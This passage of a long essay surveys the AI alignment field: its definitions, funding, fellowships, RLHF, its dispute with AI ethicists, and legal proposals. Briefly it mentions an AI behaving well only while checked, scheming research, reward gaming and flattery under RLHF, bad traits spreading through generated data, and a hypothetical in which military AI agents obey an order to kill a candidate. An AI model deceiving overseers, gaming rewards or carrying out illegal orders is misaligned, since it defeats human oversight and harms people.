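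Defenders of the narrow definitions respond with the good point that every other aim depends on being able to make a model reliably do what someone intends. If a legislature bans discrimination in hiring, for example, somebody still has to make the model obey the ban, even when an employer words an instruction to get around it. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about structural risks, arguing that techniques for aligning a model to any target would let governments hold models to rules that are hard to state exactly. Christiano's distinction also helps keep people from thinking that an obedient model is a good one.

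The reply works only if someone else is choosing the target. Soares and Fallenstein left most of the ethical questions aside, Christiano put them outside alignment, and Shah and colleagues hoped "effective governance" would supply what technical work could not. Each was a reasonable way to divide the work, provided that someone else did the rest. For the hiring model, the employer chooses the target.

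## How the field gained its own knowledge, training and recruits

In 2014, MIRI published a research agenda that offered problems to a few logicians. By September 2025, about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Besides definitions, this growth required places for newcomers to learn the ideas, funding while they learned, and then employers who could use their knowledge.

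Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the early part of this process in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups shared an interest in existential risk, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).

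The study examined four places where the community makes and passes on its ideas: online community-building, through web forums and career advice; forecasts about AI; safety research papers; and prize competitions. It found that the four reinforce one another. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group and follows the forum debates. Those debates lead the student to take a job building language models, and in their spare time the student reads papers, posted on the same forums, about making such models safer.

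The study closely describes one community but does not examine other groups in depth, including AI ethicists, who seldom write papers with safety researchers. It also does not establish what share of researchers came in by the student's route, or whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Still, its four mechanisms are a good guide to how the field recruited people before companies were hiring many of them.

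### From forums to conferences

Much of the early literature appeared on LessWrong and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a writer has to gain "significant trust" from existing members, usually by first posting good work on LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough to qualify.

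Forecasting developed alongside this literature. Students can use estimates of when AGI will arrive, or of how likely it is to end badly, to judge how urgent the work is, and donors can use them to decide how much to spend on it. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved its own forecasts far enough. The fund put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe through loss of control at 15 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070, and it would pay for an argument that lowered this figure to 7 per cent or raised it to 35. It asked entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved.

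Machine learning conferences took up the subject later. In 2019 the three main ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers, of which nine were about AI safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999, or 8.3 per cent, were about safety. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. The counts depend on where the boundary is set between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness, which is unclear, but the growth is too large to be explained by that choice.

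Of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences over the whole period, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only nine were about "control", which means limiting the damage that an untrusted model could do. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan relied on control as its second line of defence, so some of the knowledge the field uses still hardly appears there.

### Counting the people and the money

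McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then went through their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. His totals were about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

This is a count of people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out many university researchers and includes staff at broad institutes who work on other things. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with ten people, though someone there put the figure at about eighteen. One version of the list includes Apart Research, a research non-profit, twice, once with ten people and once with forty. Overall, the count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year. Extrapolating that trend gives roughly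 750 in 2026, but funding has since grown much faster.

Most of that funding comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grant-making reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building. The 2026 total was on track to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

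The broadest count of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform keeps up to date. Its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $409 million because it adds up the public grant lists of two funds, whose boundaries differ from those in Coefficient's own total. The largest funders in its November 2026 edition are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
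|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | What it said it was on track to give |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | An estimate; in June it said it was finalising more than $130m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A stated maximum, which also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | A plan in a job advertisement |
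| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Expected payments from its main 2026 round |

With seven smaller funders included, the rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and much of the 2026 total is money that funders hope to give. Even if that total is a third too high, funding would still roughly double from 2025.

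Alignment researchers outside the companies depend largely on donations, whereas lawyers and doctors have mostly earned their living from client fees, so donors can decide which problems get staff. On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding falls from roughly 70 per cent in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, but the next largest donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies the field studies.

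### Career advice and fellowships

Organisations that direct people towards the field include 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a job board, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. BlueDot now also gives people grants of up to $200,000 to change jobs. The next step for a new researcher is usually a fellowship, where they spend some months on a project under an experienced mentor.

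MATS is among the best known of these fellowships. It gives fellows a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. On the track for experimental research, research skill counted for half of the score, technical execution for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent.

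The programme then multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the projects they had applied for. Somebody from a distant subject with otherwise perfect marks would therefore have scored 80 out of 100. This is a sensible way to find people who can start work at once, but it makes entry harder for experienced engineers or social scientists with knowledge the field does not yet have.

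MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. It is hard to tell how much the programme contributed to this, because people who win a place might well have found such work anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit, notes that MATS's alumni survey had a response rate of 46 per cent and no comparison group. In another survey, from 2025, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful people are more likely to answer such surveys, but the answers suggest that fellows benefit from the credential at least as much as from the training.

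Some people complete more than one of these programmes. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which uses a dataset of more than 600 alumni, found that 13 had gone directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Adding up the graduates of different programmes therefore overstates the number of new researchers. Even so, about 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish technical fellowships in 2026. That is several times the number of technical staff McAleese counted a year earlier, and there are too few senior people to supervise the graduates.

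### A treatment that companies would pay for

Donations could keep alignment researchers in work, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave AI companies a reason to hire them. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one task, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define with a scoring formula. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot.

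For a language model, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it further on good answers written by people.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

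In the third step, developers commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The last step includes a penalty because the reward model only imitates human judgment. Without the penalty, the language model may produce strange text that scores very well but that nobody would want, much as the boat in CoastRunners scored well by circling in a lagoon.

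The commercial case became clear in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized model, the additional training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI then used much the same method for ChatGPT.

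In Abbott's terms, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave alignment researchers a treatment to go with their diagnosis. Christiano had defined the problem as getting a system to try to do what its operator wants, and a chatbot that tries to do what its user wants is also a better product. RLHF therefore created work in a company's main business, while Wiener's warning had created no work for anyone. Companies now train recruits themselves, as Anthropic does through its fellowship. In one fellowship project, a model that favored owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favor owls too. This matters for safety because bad traits can spread the same way, and filtering the data doesn't reliably remove them.

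The success of RLHF weakened the field's claim to special expertise. Abbott expected outsiders to compete for work whose results are easy to measure, and any company with machine learning engineers and paid raters can run these four steps without employing a self-described alignment researcher. The method also rewards what raters like, which includes flattery and confident mistakes. Some alignment researchers complained that it had mostly helped companies to sell chatbots sooner. Christiano replied in 2023 that the field needed a simple method working in practice before it could study the cases where that method fails. The two views are compatible. Alignment researchers were supposed to slow a company down when necessary, but they had also become useful in speeding it up, and their employers had a commercial reason to value that part of their work more.

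### Is the field too closed?

Some complaints about insularity come from inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity among the most common mistakes they thought the field had made. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

Transformer, an AI publication itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, makes the case at more length. Researchers, funders and company staff are concentrated in London and the San Francisco area, where many of them are friends, housemates or couples. When the same few people choose the problems, pay for the research and read the results, a mistaken idea can last a long time. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its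 own aims, with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They worry that people who expect to find rogue behaviour will read too much into ambiguous evidence.

The usual reply is that universities had little to offer. Most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, so academia had excluded the field too. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and outsiders could not examine the inner workings of the best models. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time its subject may be out of date. Peer review in machine learning is also a poor example to follow, since some overworked reviewers hand the papers to ChatGPT.

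This is a good reason to publish quickly but a weaker reason to leave results unchecked, because a researcher can post a result on a forum today and ask a stranger to replicate it next month. Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which has nothing to do with speed or computing power.

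Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With so small a sample, the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The study also did not include ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and those may do no better.

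The field is also becoming harder to describe as one community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the same was true of 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available. The search missed some links, but most of the growth in published research seems to come from people outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues described. Their criticism applies more to the forums, fellowships and grant-makers than to these newer authors, who probably have less influence over funding.

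### Which marks of a profession it has

Alignment meets some of the traditional criteria for a profession: it has a literature, paid jobs and a recognised way in. But no government licenses alignment researchers, and anyone can use the title. There is no agreed curriculum, and each fellowship chooses its own material and entry test. A person can reach a senior job with a doctorate in machine learning, or with no degree and a good record on the forums.

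The field has only a proposed code of conduct, which nobody has to follow. Navaie has drafted eight principles for safety research, with a scoring scheme and rules on what to disclose when full openness would be dangerous or would reveal company secrets. The principles deal with evidence and would make claims easier for outsiders to check. They omit most of what a medical or legal code covers, such as duties to clients or what to do when an employer asks for something improper.

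A medical board can stop a doctor from practising by taking away their licence. Alignment researchers have no licence to lose, and the nearest equivalent is losing the support of a funder or a forum. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "contrary to the values of SFF". According to Manifund, an earlier grant had already been paid. The fund could not stop another donor from supporting him or a company from hiring him.

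## The dispute between alignment researchers and AI ethicists

By 2023 alignment researchers had donors, fellowships and jobs inside the leading AI companies. AI ethicists had meanwhile studied systems already in use, such as software that recognises faces or screens job applicants. Their own conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. The two groups had disagreed for some time, but few outsiders noticed until ChatGPT made AI a political subject and governments had to decide whom to consult.

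### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and in the same passage asked about propaganda and the loss of jobs. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, accepted that misinformation and effects on work were real risks but argued that the letter misdescribed them.

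The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, disowned the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's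 priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An opinion essay in Scientific American responded by listing existing harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers.

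Both sides were doing boundary work, much as Tyndall did with the church and the engineers. The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which placed it among the problems that governments take to scientists and security officials. The list of signatories also identified scientists whom governments could consult. The ethicists blamed "people and corporations" and so treated AI as a problem of business conduct, which governments handle with labour law and regulators. Mitchell's remark about the institute's supporters also weakened her rivals' claim to be disinterested experts.

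That July the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. They were claiming the word "safety", and some of the authority and money that came with it, for a wider group of experts.

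Some people worked with both sides. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports a declaration signed by Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Commenting on the declaration, Nelson said that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. In November, Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting of safety and fairness researchers, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

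### The ethicists' case

The ethicists' main argument is that the word "alignment" makes a question about power look like an engineering problem. Bristow and colleagues note that "misalignment" sounds like a euphemism when an employer's software ranks women below equally qualified men. The word "alignment" also suggests two well-defined things to bring into line, but people's preferences conflict, and combining them into one collective preference raises serious mathematical difficulties.

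Even one person's preferences can be a poor target, because disadvantaged people often learn to expect less. Suppose a company has passed a woman over for promotion so often that she stops applying. A system that infers preferences from behaviour will treat her as not wanting promotion and may stop showing her vacancies. More data about her behaviour won't correct this. Somebody has to judge that her situation is unjust, and a machine learning researcher has no special training for that.

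A second argument is that work on unlikely catastrophes takes attention, talent and funding away from people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument and its result "deferred justice". The claim about money is hard to establish. Much of the funding for alignment comes from donors who chose the field because they feared a catastrophe, and they might not have paid for research on hiring software instead. The argument is more convincing about politicians' time, since a minister who spends a summit on extinction can't spend the same hours on wrongful arrests.

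Ethicists also point out that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, and it lets executives call for regulation of future systems while they avoid questions about copyright or surveillance. This is a good reason to be suspicious of executives, but the risk of extinction could still be real.

Many ethicists also thought the danger was hype. Critics in 2023 called language models "spicy autocorrect" and argued that fears of losing control assumed abilities the systems did not have. That objection is much less convincing now that researchers use language models to read and classify thousands of papers on this dispute.

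### The alignment researchers' case

Alignment researchers reply that loss of control is a different kind of problem. An auditor can check a lending system for bias by comparing its decisions across groups of applicants, because the system isn't trying to fool anyone. A system with aims of its own might behave well only while people were checking it, so an auditor could review all its past decisions and find nothing wrong. Researchers who worry about this want to study what happens inside the model.

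The argument has some force, but the two problems are less distinct than it implies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that some accounts of discrimination also depend on how an algorithm reaches its decisions. A fairness auditor who uses such an account needs to look inside the model too.

Alignment researchers also argue about priorities. Some compare work on bias alone to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Whether the comparison is fair depends mostly on how likely people think AI is to escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues consider one of the root differences between the groups. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, compared with eight for a one-in-a-billion chance, so a person who believes the higher figure will rank the risk above almost any present harm.

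The two groups also tend to weigh harms differently, so agreeing on the odds wouldn't end the dispute. Alignment researchers often count everyone equally, including future generations, so they give the most weight to whichever harm is largest in total. Ethicists more often give priority to people who are already badly off. On that view, a harm that repeatedly falls on the same minority is worse than its size suggests.

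Engineers have another complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethicists ask for justice or inclusion, but an engineer may not know what to change in a model to provide them. Sometimes the advice is at fault. In other cases, the right advice is to leave the model alone and change who may use it, or not to use it at all.

### Who works with whom

If the two groups do separate work, their publications should show it. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI and machine learning conferences, five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept every paper that matched at least one term. They then used a language model to remove papers about other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

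Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A score of 1 is pure safety and 0 is pure ethics, while a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together. They then dropped everyone with a single paper and mapped co-authorship among the remaining 4,564.

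Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. They describe these as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or ethics, which can't be right. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51 per cent) had mixed records. Two people who had each published only on opposite sides could not have written a paper together, because the joint paper would appear in both records and make at least one of them mixed. The collaborations between the groups must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom the calculation apparently assigned to whichever side they leaned towards.

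The method also exaggerates the separation. A joint paper helps determine the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get the same label even if they chose one another without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that does not correct the problem, because it also breaks the link between a shared paper and a shared label.

They also asked how many people hold the two groups together. For every pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58 per cent of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile, but their own comparison with random labels makes this look much less unusual:

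| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

In most research networks, a few very productive people connect everyone else, so most links between any two groups in this network would run through such people. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because most of those pairs have never written together and the labelling problem affects them less. Safety and ethics authors are about a fifth less likely to be within reach of each other than chance would predict. The separation is real, but much milder than one would infer from the 83.1 per cent figure.

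### A wider safety literature

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gives a very different picture of AI safety. In November 2023, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a term for a stage of a system's life, such as training or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383 after screening.

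Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train an image classifier when some training labels are wrong. Others covered attacks on models, or robots that try dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making aircraft and power stations reliable, and that people are wrong to identify it with the fear of extinction.

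Much of that breadth comes from the search, which included the word "robust" and so brought in statisticians and control engineers who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The indexes leave out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and cover few of the preprints in which alignment researchers publish first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Their search also had no terms for fairness or bias, so it could not show how safety researchers relate to ethicists.

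Roytburg and Miller took their safety terms from surveys built around the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and added phrases such as "power-seeking" and "loss of control". They also included the two main ethics conferences. Their sample therefore contains more of the people who were arguing in 2023. The two studies are compatible because one describes the topics of a literature and the other describes who writes with whom. Safety research can cover a wide range of subjects even if safety researchers seldom write with ethicists.

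Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later examined the two fields together in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, this time adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model graded each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these grades, 95.4 per cent of the papers fell into a category called "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other side.

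The authors describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but a low grade can't show that. A paper on bias in credit scoring gets a low grade simply because of its subject. The authors also don't compare the two fields with other neighbouring fields, which may ignore each other just as much. The grades are rough, too. When the researchers graded 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate. It became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own grades.

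Ethicists wrote 26 of the 32 hostile papers, and safety researchers wrote six. Safety researchers were more likely than ethicists to mention the other field, though usually in passing. Abbott's model would predict this pattern if safety researchers had the stronger position, since a group that already has the money and the jobs gains little from attacking a rival.

### What the researchers think

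In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about the use of human subjects in AI safety and ethics. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance and 10 normative work such as philosophy, and 77 said they belonged to more than one field.

Survey respondents rated the severity of several hypothetical risks. As a group, they placed both biased decisions and human extinction among the more serious, and their ratings of each risk hardly differed by discipline. If researchers in general shared these views, the 2023 dispute would have had little to do with which harms matter.

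They disagreed more about evidence. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more research with human subjects than they were doing, but compared with sociotechnical researchers, technical researchers saw less advantage in it over computational methods. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. One thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, who wanted acceptance as a theorist, avoided studies with people because colleagues would dismiss such work as "'woman' research". Cost also mattered. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000.

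The sample probably makes the field look friendlier than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was set up to bring these groups together, and people who despise the other side have little reason to attend. Even there, one governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

### Does safety just mean preventing harm?

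Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, propose removing the boundary. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Research on biased hiring software would therefore belong to the field as fully as research on rogue agents.

They ask which concept would be best to have, and do not claim that everyone already uses the term this way. A good concept, by their two tests, should explain why the recognised kinds of safety research belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm. They compare their proposal with two narrower ones, one limiting the field to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

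On the first test, the catastrophic definition leaves out too much. Many standard safety topics, such as making models resist attack, concern present systems as much as future ones. The same cause can also produce both kinds of harm. A language model can write hate speech or bomb instructions because its training text contained such material. The engineering definition also leaves out too much, since it excludes one of the field's central projects, theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power.

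For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They argue that the first community will prevent the most harm because it rejects no useful project in advance. They also expect the second community to reward the wrong thing, because if two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that described its result in terms of future catastrophe would count as doing safety research.

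The best objection is that catastrophic risk needs a protected place of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of it in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), saying that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Albergotti, a journalist, also worried that if the people who guard against AI-designed weapons also decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures should be, opponents of the second task may cut the budget for both. The political danger was real, since some governments later dropped bias from their AI institutes' remits, but this hurt the work on bias rather than the work on catastrophic risk.

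Nelson told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad meaning and that Britain's new institute had narrowed it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry about priorities by saying that, under their definition, work on catastrophes loses only its automatic priority. It should still come first, but only if it prevents more harm than other work, and they suspect that it doesn't.

This reply is correct about their imagined community, which ranks every project accurately by the harm it will prevent. Real funders can't do that, because the ranking depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the two groups dispute. A shared name would move that dispute into the field's grant committees, where the side with more members would win. Separate budgets are a crude solution, but they let both kinds of work continue while nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

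Ethicists have their own reason to hesitate. To show that their definition isn't trivially broad, Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research it would exclude, including much of the work on power and legitimacy and some work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, which are central concerns of AI ethics. Under this definition, an ethicist who measures bias is a safety researcher, but one who asks whether an employer should have such power over applicants may not be. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, raised a similar concern in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had promised in a speech to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harms to individuals and communities, but Chen objected that the speech still anchored policy to "safe AI".

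### Which settlement this is

No single settlement in Abbott's table covers the whole relationship. The two groups have divided much of the technical work without negotiating it. About a fifth of the disengaged papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified dealt with making models robust to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 hostile ones did. Ethicists don't want that work, just as alignment researchers seldom claim research done jointly with affected communities. But while architects and structural engineers know that they are working on the same building, in AI one group's remedy can cause the harm that the other group studies. For example, methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made some models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups.

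Alignment researchers and ethicists divide testing roughly by client. Both groups examine models and argue about what the tests prove, but alignment researchers do this largely for developers and for donors who fear a catastrophe, while ethicists more often act for the people a system affects. This division is unlikely to last if the stronger group wants more work. Alignment researchers have more money, and Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment already covers a biased lending system, so they could take over much of the testing for bias, especially where companies have cut their ethics teams.

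Alignment researchers and AI ethicists still disagree over which values a model should follow. In the 2026 study, roughly a third of both the bridging and the hostile papers dealt with moral reasoning or with training models on human preferences. About a tenth of the disengaged papers dealt with each subject. The bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, while many of the hostile ones argue that no method can combine contested values into a single target. If companies accept the bridging view, ethicists will probably have an advisory role, like a hospital chaplain's. The hostile view would give ethicists, or the public, a say in whether to build the system at all, which few developers have offered them.

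## Claims from law, economics, philosophy and safety engineering

AI ethicists mostly argued that alignment researchers were working on the wrong harms. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and safety engineers have more often argued that alignment is an old problem that their discipline already has ways to handle. Abbott called this type of claim a reduction. In a reduction, a group redescribes a problem as a case of something it already treats, as doctors did with heavy drinking, and so uses its abstract knowledge "to annex new areas".

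Reducing alignment to a problem from another discipline can persuade everyone without giving that discipline any of the work. Alignment researchers may agree that their problem resembles a badly written contract, cite the economists who said so, and keep training models themselves. The discipline gains more if its claim changes how people build or test AI, and more still if its own members control part of that work.

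### Law: agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, much as the law treats a person who acts for somebody else. An employee owes her employer loyalty only within the law, and if she steals on his orders, she is still guilty of theft. An AI system that simply does what its user wants, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", has no such limit.

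In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had a duty to disobey. Under Christiano's definition, the agents would be aligned, because they were trying to do what their operator wanted. Prosecution is a weak deterrent, since the law often gives officials immunity and an AI agent does not fear prison.

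O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They call the second requirement "law-alignment" and prefer it to giving a model moral values, because a company's staff choose those values, while legislatures and courts make the law. In early 2024, for example, critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into its Gemini image generator. Google had adjusted the generator to show more diverse people, and it drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

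Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers should use the law's methods and institutions as well as its rules. Suppose a developer has told a model to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to find out who runs several anonymous social media accounts. The model could reason as a judge would, by comparing similar cases and considering the instruction's purpose. An assistant that handles someone's money could follow the duties the law places on agents and trustees, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and requesting clarification when instructions are unclear. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a minimum, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

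Law-alignment handles the hiring model well where the law bans sex discrimination in hiring, because a law-following model refuses the employer's order to rank women lower. This corrects the weakness of the narrow definitions, under which the employer alone chose the model's target. Where no such ban exists, the model still follows the order.

Some alignment researchers doubted that the law would add much. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal posted on LessWrong, one reader argued that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That is true only if the people whose preferences the AI follows want the law obeyed, and the president in the scenario does not.

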